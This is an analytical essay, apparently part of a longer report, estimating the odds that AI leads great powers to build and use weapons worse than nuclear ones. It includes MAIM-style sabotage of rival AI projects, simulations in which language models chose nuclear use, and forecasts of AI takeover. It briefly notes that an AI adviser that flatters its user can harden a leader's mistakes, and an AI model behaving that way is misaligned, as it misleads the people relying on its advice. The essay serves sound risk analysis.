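A first strike is hard because many things have to go right at once. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 hidden launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. A real attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse all of it. Fearon therefore thinks that even a very capable AI system couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. He also cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND, that combining the readings of enough sensors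 to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, including a quantum one.

The defender can also make the problem harder. It can scatter decoys and move its real launchers according to private coin flips, which no intelligence can predict. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships. A country that feared a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs some other way, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, or smuggle them into enemy cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them.

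Some of these measures would be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is outside its owner's direct protection, and a missile that accepts no signals after launch is safe from hackers but can't be called back. Fearon concedes that the race to restore a weakened deterrent would bring new risks. He also admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear strategy might not be among the five biggest problems then.

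Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This objection is fair if AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people, but it is weaker in the world that best suits the 60-Second War, where AI levels off for some years and the defender could use it to design decoys.

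A more practical difficulty is that Fearon's countermeasures protect a country only once they are in place, and he accepts that the speed of deployment depends on politics and organisation. Decoy trucks might take months and new submarines many years, though the attacker's sensors and interceptors would take time too. Cyberattacks involve the shortest delays. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes them as the area where AGI could most plausibly far outperform people, but notes that no cyberattack so far has disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine.

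Fearon thinks AI might make attackers more cautious in one respect. If neither side could be sure hackers had stayed out of its systems, neither could count on a complicated operation going to plan. But if only one side could find every intrusion in its own networks and shut down its enemy's networks, it would gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

If Fearon is right, the worst case in the preventive-war calculation will not happen, because b never falls to zero. Leaders might still fear that worst case. The analyst Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

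Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike than about a planned first strike. He compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to an auction, in which states bid by running risks. North Korea has only 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but no American president can safely invade it. In a war over Taiwan, the losing side could raise the risk of nuclear war instead of giving up, so the outcome would depend heavily on which side cared more. Better AI would help a country win battles, but it wouldn't necessarily make it more willing to risk its cities.

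### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use great powers' fear of each other's AI to restrain them. They argue that no great power will let a rival get far ahead, because the rival could use its AI to threaten that power's survival, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each country will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and will hold back from such projects itself because it expects others to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think great powers are already in this situation by default.

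The sabotage would start covertly, with spies finding out what a project was doing and insiders or hackers then spoiling its training so that the finished system performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the building or threaten other things the rival valued. To stop the last steps from leading to a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these stages clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

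They also want the data centres to stay vulnerable. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even rumours of such a site might frighten a rival into acting. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

Critics doubt that the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Unlike a missile in Cuba, which was either there or not, an AI project becomes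 more dangerous gradually, and each new version may look only slightly worse than the last.

Cyberattacks would avoid some of these objections because they don't require bombing anyone, but experts disagree about whether they could stop a determined project for long. Quiet sabotage is also a poor deterrent, as Perimeter was while it was secret. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and its government won't be deterred by an attack it never noticed. Mueller points to a related problem for the victim, which can't easily deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate if it doesn't know whom to blame.

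Even if sabotage worked, it might have to happen many times. Suppose that each serious attack on a data centre carried a 5 per cent chance of escalating into war, an invented figure. After ten such attacks, the chance of at least one war would be

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent.

The proposal is therefore much safer if the threat alone is enough. It also depends on the dangerous work happening in a few enormous buildings. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave saboteurs without an obvious target.

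*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. Under its strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. But China might see the protection of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid.

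A successful stand-off would delay superintelligence but allow less threatening AI to keep improving research and industry, so it could lengthen the research window. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the stand-off to last for decades, but both countries might use the extra years to design weapons, with help from AI that neither considered dangerous enough to sabotage.

### Language models as national leaders

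AI might also lead to war by giving bad advice. A King's College London study that made headlines in February 2026 let language models make the decisions in simulated international crises. AI Frontiers reports that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

If that figure counts every crisis in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at any point, the chance of use on any one turn could have been much lower. In a crisis of 20 turns, a 14 per cent chance on each turn would be enough, because 1 − 0.86^20 is about 95 per cent. The figure also doesn't distinguish between one battlefield weapon and an all-out attack. Above all, nobody dies in a simulation, and a model trained on thousands of stories about nuclear crises may simply be continuing one. Human leaders have gone through several real crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon.

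AI Frontiers argues that such experiments test a decision no government will hand over to AI. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published to suppliers found none for AI that would make nuclear decisions. Leaders also usually trust their own judgement. This is good evidence about the present, and it is consistent with the Soviet decision to keep officers in charge of Perimeter.

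Leaders may still rely on AI without handing over the decision. AI can filter the reports that reach a president and estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Rendall and his co-authors cite Kenneth Payne's warning that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI system that assumed its opponents were perfectly rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. AI is also already used for targeting in conventional war. It helped American forces find and sort the more than 10,000 targets they struck in the first four weeks of their 2026 war with Iran. In a war between the United States and China, a list that long could easily include radars or command posts that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces.

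Faster weapons would leave less time to catch such a mistake. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack, and hypersonic weapons guided with the help of AI could cut that to less than ten. Leaders under that much pressure tend to adopt the first idea proposed, and in the Cuban missile crisis some of the most dangerous American ideas came first.

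RAND researchers doubt that AI would directly trigger a major war, but they list six ways it could help to cause one: bad advice, shifts in power that encourage aggression, preventive attacks, lower costs of fighting, social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, and accidents. The effect of lower costs fits Fearon's condition. If robots replaced most soldiers and a war cost each side 0.04 instead of 0.1, a fall of just over 0.08 in a state's chance of winning would be enough to tempt it into war. But robots wouldn't protect cities from nuclear weapons, so lower costs matter more for wars that both sides expect to keep limited.

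### How often great powers fight

Past wars give a rough idea of the risk before AI changes it. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in at least seven wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Austrian War of 1859, the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, and the two world wars. Since 1945 they have fought at most one, the Korean War, which counts only if China was already a great power when its troops fought the Americans there.

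A record of no wars doesn't mean the chance of one is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to allow for this, estimates the yearly chance as (wars + 1)/(years + 2).

| Period | Wars | Estimated chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1945 | 7 | 6.1% | 46% |
| 1945–2026, counting Korea | 1 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 1945–2026, not counting Korea | 0 | 1.2% | 11% |

Which row to use depends on whether great-power war has become rarer. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it has, as part of a long decline in violence. The table offers some support for this, because if great-power wars had continued at the old average rate, the chance of 81 years without one would have been only about 1 per cent.

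That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because it begins just after the worst war in history and assumes that wars are evenly spread over time, when they come in clusters. Four of the seven fell between 1853 and 1871, after nearly four decades in which the great powers had avoided fighting each other. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states of all kinds since the 1820s, and calculated that the post-war peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Very large wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades can't prove much, so Clauset's result leaves open whether the danger has fallen.

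The reasons for the peace matter more than its length, because if nuclear deterrence produced it and AI weakens deterrence, the lower rates in the table could be too optimistic. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the peace to careful and sometimes barely successful management. Leaders in Washington and Moscow could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, understood each other's nuclear red lines and could keep some distance from the smaller countries fighting on their behalf. AI could weaken several of these safeguards by speeding up fighting and filling a crisis with convincing fakes.

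Smaller wars give the great powers many chances to collide. There were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the number of conflicts by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure for a direct fight, and the share in which efforts to calm things down fail. To use invented figures, suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, 10 per cent draw in rival great powers, 5 per cent of those become dangerous and diplomats defuse 97 per cent of the dangerous ones. The yearly chance of a great-power war is then

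60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If diplomats defused only 90 per cent of crises, the risk would rise to 3 per cent. Most of the safety comes from defusing crises, so a modest loss of skill or time in handling them could more than triple the risk.

Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about uncertainty. If AI has an equal chance of multiplying or dividing the yearly risk of all-out war by ten, the expected risk rises about fivefold, because the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and RAND's researchers would presumably choose a smaller one. But when the initial risk is low, AI can add much more danger than it can remove.

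All of these figures are for great-power wars of any kind, which may not involve nuclear weapons, let alone worse ones. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two and a half years, and the United States did not use its atomic bombs there.

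## What the cases share, where they differ and what odds they suggest

As Korea showed, the odds of a worse-than-nuclear war depend on separate judgements about whether great powers would build such weapons, whether they would fight each other, and whether they would use the weapons if they did. Past weapons programmes are the best evidence about building, because governments have faced that choice several times and left some record of their reasons.

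### Eight weapons compared

The first four weapons in the table went ahead and the other four did not. The last row shows which sense of "irrational" fits each case best: acting on a false belief, serving an organisation at the state's expense, falling into an arms-race trap, or deliberately looking reckless.

| | Hydrogen bomb (US) | Soviet biological weapons | Perimeter (USSR) | Poseidon (Russia) | Giant bombs (US) | Doomsday machine (US) | American biological weapons | Mirror bacteria |
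|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Built | Built in secret | Built, with officers in charge | Being built and tested | Shelved | Never ordered | Given up | Not built, but no ban |
| Fear of a rival, and was it right? | Strong; right about Soviet ability, wrong about a Soviet lead | Strong in public claims; wrong after 1969 | Strong; warning times really were short | Strong; exaggerated | Grew after the Tsar Bomba, which was real | General fear of Soviet attack; partly right | Moderate; right | None yet |
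| Trust in existing deterrence | Divided | Low at first | Low | Falling | High | Shaken but repairable | High | Not yet at issue |
| Apparent military use | Some | Unclear | Clear | Limited | Very little | Deterrence only | Little | Almost none |
| Danger to the builder | Low | Moderate | Some, in a crisis | Low | Possibly high | Total | Moderate | Probably extreme |
| Cost | New plants | Tens of thousands of staff | Unknown | New submarines and a base | High for the area destroyed | $10–100 billion in Kahn's guess | Far below nuclear weapons | About $0.5 billion |
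| Secrecy | Secret debate, public decision | Extreme | High | Low | High | None | Public renunciation | None |
| Organised lobby | Strong | Strong | Little known | Weapon designers | One laboratory, some officers | None | Weak | None |
| Outside review | Yes, but overruled | None | None known | None known | Yes, hostile | Informal, hostile | Yes, broad | Yes, international |
| Sense of "irrational" | Arms-race trap | Organisations' interests, helped by false beliefs | None clearly | False belief, some deliberate menace | Organisation's interests | Deliberate recklessness | None | False belief in control |

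The clearest difference between the two groups is how much people trusted their existing deterrent. Each of the first four weapons went ahead while influential people doubted that existing weapons would be enough. The American officials who turned down giant bombs and biological weapons thought their ordinary nuclear forces worked better. Danger to the builder also matters, since no government is known to have ordered a weapon it expected to destroy its own country.

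These two factors have never strongly favored opposite choices, so the cases can't show what a government would do if it had lost its ability to retaliate and its only remaining remedy looked suicidal.

Whether leaders thought they could tolerate being the side without a weapon seems to have mattered more than its military usefulness or the accuracy of their fears about a rival. The Soviet biological programme and Poseidon both went ahead despite having limited military use. Nixon gave up biological weapons although the Soviet Union had them, and Soviet officials expanded theirs while warning of an American programme that no longer existed.

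Lobbies were most successful when nobody independent could check their claims, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme, though the hydrogen bomb went ahead despite outside review.

Eight cases can't support conclusions much firmer than these. If each of the eight factors between the first and last rows were present in four cases chosen at random, any one factor would have a 1 in 70 chance of matching the four weapons that went ahead, and there would be about an 11 per cent chance that at least one of the eight matched. Anyone rating the factors also knows how each case ended, which makes a match even more likely. Three of the four weapons that went ahead were Soviet or Russian, and the refusals by governments were American, so the political systems may explain part of the difference, although the Soviet Union did reject a fully automatic Perimeter.

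None of the eight cases required a mad ruler, but the irrational decisions on record mostly produced wasteful or redundant weapons. A government would have to make a much worse mistake to build a weapon that would kill its own people.

### How AI could change these factors

AI could do the most damage by weakening trust in deterrence, though nuclear experts may worry about this less than the scenario requires. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 such experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster saw 1 per cent. The median respondent did not change their forecast when asked to suppose that missile submarines became easier to detect. That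 is a reason to doubt that better detection would lead straight to panic, but leaders in the 60-Second War fear a much larger change, in which submarines become impossible to hide.

AI advisers might correct some false beliefs, or ask how a weapon would help win a war, a question that secrecy kept most Soviet officials from asking. But the ministry that wanted the weapon would probably also choose the adviser and control its information. An AI system that tends to agree with its user could make a mistaken leader more confident. Good advice would help even less with an arms-race trap, because the states in it may already be reasoning correctly.

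Easier verification would help more with the trap. AI could compare satellite images, purchases and shipping records to look for undeclared factories. It might also inspect a secret laboratory and tell the other side only whether the laboratory was keeping to an agreement. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The method would also work better for weapons that need factories than for a disease that could be developed in a few rooms. But AI could also make cheating easier to hide, because automated research would leave fewer potential defectors.

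A useful and feasible safeguard may still not be adopted. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. They gave it only a 15 per cent chance of being set up, rising to 25 per cent if someone spent $500 million on the effort. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an event page about the same research, describes such a mechanism as the most promising policy for reducing the risk, ahead of better-known ideas such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

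Cheaper research and production would weaken the protection that Kahn saw in a high price. But a later government might find it easier to close a programme with 50 staff than one with 30,000, because far fewer careers would depend on it. The companies that supply the AI could still lobby to keep it open.

AI might also make a dangerous weapon look safer for its owner. A government that trusted an AI-designed vaccine would lose its best reason not to build a disease weapon, even if the vaccine later failed.

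### An illustrative estimate

Martin's five steps can turn these judgements into rough odds. Each number below is the chance that a step happens during the research window, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The fourth step here is large-scale use of the new weapon, which is slightly narrower than Martin's "extreme" escalation. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

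| Step | Low | High | Why it might be low | Why it might be high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the weapon possible in time | 0.3 | 0.7 | A short window or slow factories | A long window or a weapon that needs little construction |
| A great power decides to build it | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leaders still trust nuclear deterrence | Several governments doubt it |
| Great powers go to war | 0.2 | 0.4 | The new weapon frightens both sides | AI causes shifts in power and faster crises |
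| Someone uses the weapon | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leaders hold back, as they have since 1945 | A loser is desperate or control fails |
| Civilisation ends | 0.5 | 0.7 | Some regions escape and recover | Nobody can contain the effects |

Multiplying the low inputs gives

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 per cent.

The high inputs give

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

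The second result is about 40 times the first, although no input rises by more than a factor of 2.5. People who disagree only modestly about each step can therefore reach very different totals.

The last step is about the end of civilisation, but a war could be worse than nuclear war without ending it. Leaving out that step gives the chance of a great-power war in which someone uses the new weapon on a large scale. That chance is 0.24 per cent with the low inputs and 7 per cent with the high ones.

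The chance that the weapon gets built depends partly on how many governments could make it. If each of three great powers had an independent 20 per cent chance of building it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent. An estimate of 0.2 for all three together therefore assumes that each is quite unlikely to build it. But none of the eight weapons compared was both built and clearly worse than an all-out nuclear war, so even 0.2 could be too high for a true doomsday weapon.

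The range for war fits the historical record fairly well. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. The new weapon could lower that figure by frightening leaders into caution, or raise it by giving a rival a reason to attack before the weapon is ready.

The survey by Williams and colleagues offers a rough comparison for the chance that such weapons would be used in a war. Its median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Tripling the experts' 5 per cent gives a 15 per cent chance by 2045, so even with such a conflict they would expect the world to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 per cent chance and thought it would only double the risk. Leaders might be even more reluctant to use a weapon that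 could spread to their own people than a nuclear one, so a 0.2 chance of use is easier to defend than 0.5, unless people have lost control of their forces.

The figures for the end of civilisation look high. Most researchers doubt that an all-out nuclear war would cause extinction, and a weapon could kill more people than such a war and still leave billions alive. If the figure were 0.05, the low estimate would fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The probability could therefore be below 0.1 per cent, though it could also be above 5 per cent.

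### How much depends on the first two steps

The first two steps correspond to Martin's conditions that there is enough time and that a government makes an "irrational" decision. The chance that both happen is 0.06 with the low inputs and 0.35 with the high ones. The next table varies these two steps separately from the other three.

| | Last three steps low | Last three steps high |
|---|---|---|
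| **First two steps low** | 0.12% | 0.84% |
| **First two steps high** | 0.70% | 4.9% |

Raising only the first two inputs makes the catastrophe almost six times as likely. If both conditions were certain to hold, its chance would be 2 per cent with the low inputs and 14 per cent with the high ones. Someone who grants Martin's conditions before judging the story is estimating those larger figures.

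The decision to build is also the step where a single policy change could reduce the odds most. An agreement that cut the chance of that decision from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the high estimate from 4.9 to about 0.5 per cent, even if every other input stayed high.

### What the multiplication gets wrong

The steps share causes. A hostile world with fast-moving AI would make the weapon, the decision to build it, war and use all more likely. Suppose that the low inputs describe a calm world, the high ones describe a hostile world, and the two worlds are equally likely. The overall chance is then the average of 0.12 per cent for the calm world and 4.9 per cent for the hostile one, which is 2.5 per cent. Estimating each step separately would mean multiplying the average inputs of 0.5, 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6, which gives only 1.1 per cent, less than half the overall chance.

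Making each step conditional on the earlier ones solves this in principle, but people find it hard to imagine a world in which three alarming things have already happened, and tend to estimate the next step's probability as if they were still in today's world. They may also avoid numbers close to 1. If each of the five inputs is a fifth too low, the product is only about a third of what it should be (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Splitting the same story into ten steps would make the error larger.

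*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest essay, tries to avoid this by starting with an overall estimate for AI-related catastrophes and dividing it among categories meant to cover every possibility. This makes it harder to forget a route, but the results depend heavily on the starting figure, which comes mostly from the forecasting website Metaculus. According to the essay, reviewers who used the same step-by-step framework for a different AI risk reached answers about six orders of magnitude apart, which is the difference between 10 per cent and one in ten million.

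Such disagreement is no reason to settle on a low number, and arguably no reason to settle on a high one either. A commenter in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* makes the first point about AI risk generally, saying that difficulty in forecasting "should widen your range of estimates".

The five steps also leave out several routes to a similar disaster. A country could use automated factories to build a far larger nuclear arsenal, or start a crash programme after war had begun. A disease could also escape from a laboratory in peacetime, without the third and fourth steps. If these routes together were as likely as the one in the estimate, the total probability would roughly double.

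Forecasters who try to list every danger still expect to miss some. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave 12 per cent to a world war, 10 per cent to AI and 2.2 per cent to biological weapons. They then gave 21 per cent to something that was not on their list, which had more than a dozen entries. (The categories overlap, so a world war fought with an AI-designed disease would count under three of them.)

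Finally, the historical cases come from a world that survived. If 100 worlds had each run a 30 per cent risk of destroying themselves during the Cold War, about 70 would have survived. Historians in those worlds would see no such catastrophe in their past, just as they would in a world that had never been in danger. Near misses can therefore be more informative than the fact that we survived. 80,000 Hours describes one from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The spy plane's pilot turned back before the fighters met.

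This bias has limits, because most wars leave plenty of survivors. A nuclear war that killed 360 million people would have left billions alive, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence that such wars are uncommon. Our survival is much weaker evidence about weapons that would leave no survivors. The sample would also miss any secret programme that nobody exposed and any weapon that a cautious official quietly turned down.

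### Other people's estimates

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, has given one of the few estimates of a danger close to this one. In April 2023 he put the chance that most people would die for reasons other than an AI takeover at 9 per cent, counting deaths that followed directly from building powerful AI or came during the rapid change soon afterwards. His examples were more destructive war and terrorism. He gave another 11 per cent to most people dying because of an AI takeover. He told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he had thought about most of these questions only in passing.

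Christiano's 9 per cent covers terrorism and wars fought with existing weapons as well as new ones, so it should be larger than the five-step estimate. The high estimate of 5 per cent would make this one route more than half of his total, and the low estimate would make it about one seventy-fifth. A more recent essay, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8 per cent. That figure includes a lasting tyranny that kills nobody, so its closeness to Christiano's is partly a coincidence.

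In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precisely worded question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, who tried to persuade one another before giving final answers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The newest comparable figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

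| Source | What it measures | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Most people die for reasons other than an AI takeover | Around the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* | A global catastrophe from any cause | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
| The same tournament, reported by Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% | By 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% |
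| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | By 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | AI causes an existential catastrophe while people still control it | If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% |
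| 80,000 Hours | War directly causes an existential catastrophe | Next century | 0.05–2% |

The estimate from 80,000 Hours is the closest match, because it concerns war and an outcome from which humanity would not recover. It overlaps the lower part of the five-step range. It also covers wars with every kind of weapon, so anyone who accepts it should consider 5 per cent too high for this one route.

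80,000 Hours reaches its figure partly through the work of the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a statistical model to battle deaths in wars since 1816. The model suggests that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars in a century would then give

1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^50 ≈ 1.5 per cent.

80,000 Hours considers this too high, because such a war would have to be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War and leaders would have strong reasons to stop it before then. *Can a war cause human extinction?* points out that a related estimate of 1 per cent assumes the extinction risk per war is half as large if peace has become more durable, an assumption that was chosen rather than measured. Weapons that don't yet exist are a further problem for any such model, because they could make future wars deadlier in ways that wars fought with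 cannons and rifles don't show.

Experts in the 2026 survey thought an AI-related catastrophe was more likely if AI progressed quickly. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of one by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5 per cent if AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the faster scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI. Respondents said rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

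Larger figures in the news usually measure something milder. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from cyberattacks, weapons and other uses of AI for mass harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the study, counts more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) found that 40 per cent of the experts it surveyed expected another world war by 2036. That figure is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the probability of war.

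It is hard to know which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. People who did better on the short-term questions did not differ consistently from the others in their views about long-term risks.

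This record is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress in AI, including any low estimate for the first of the five steps. It is much weaker evidence about the other four, because a forecaster who misjudged how soon a machine would solve olympiad problems could still be right that a president will refuse to release a disease.
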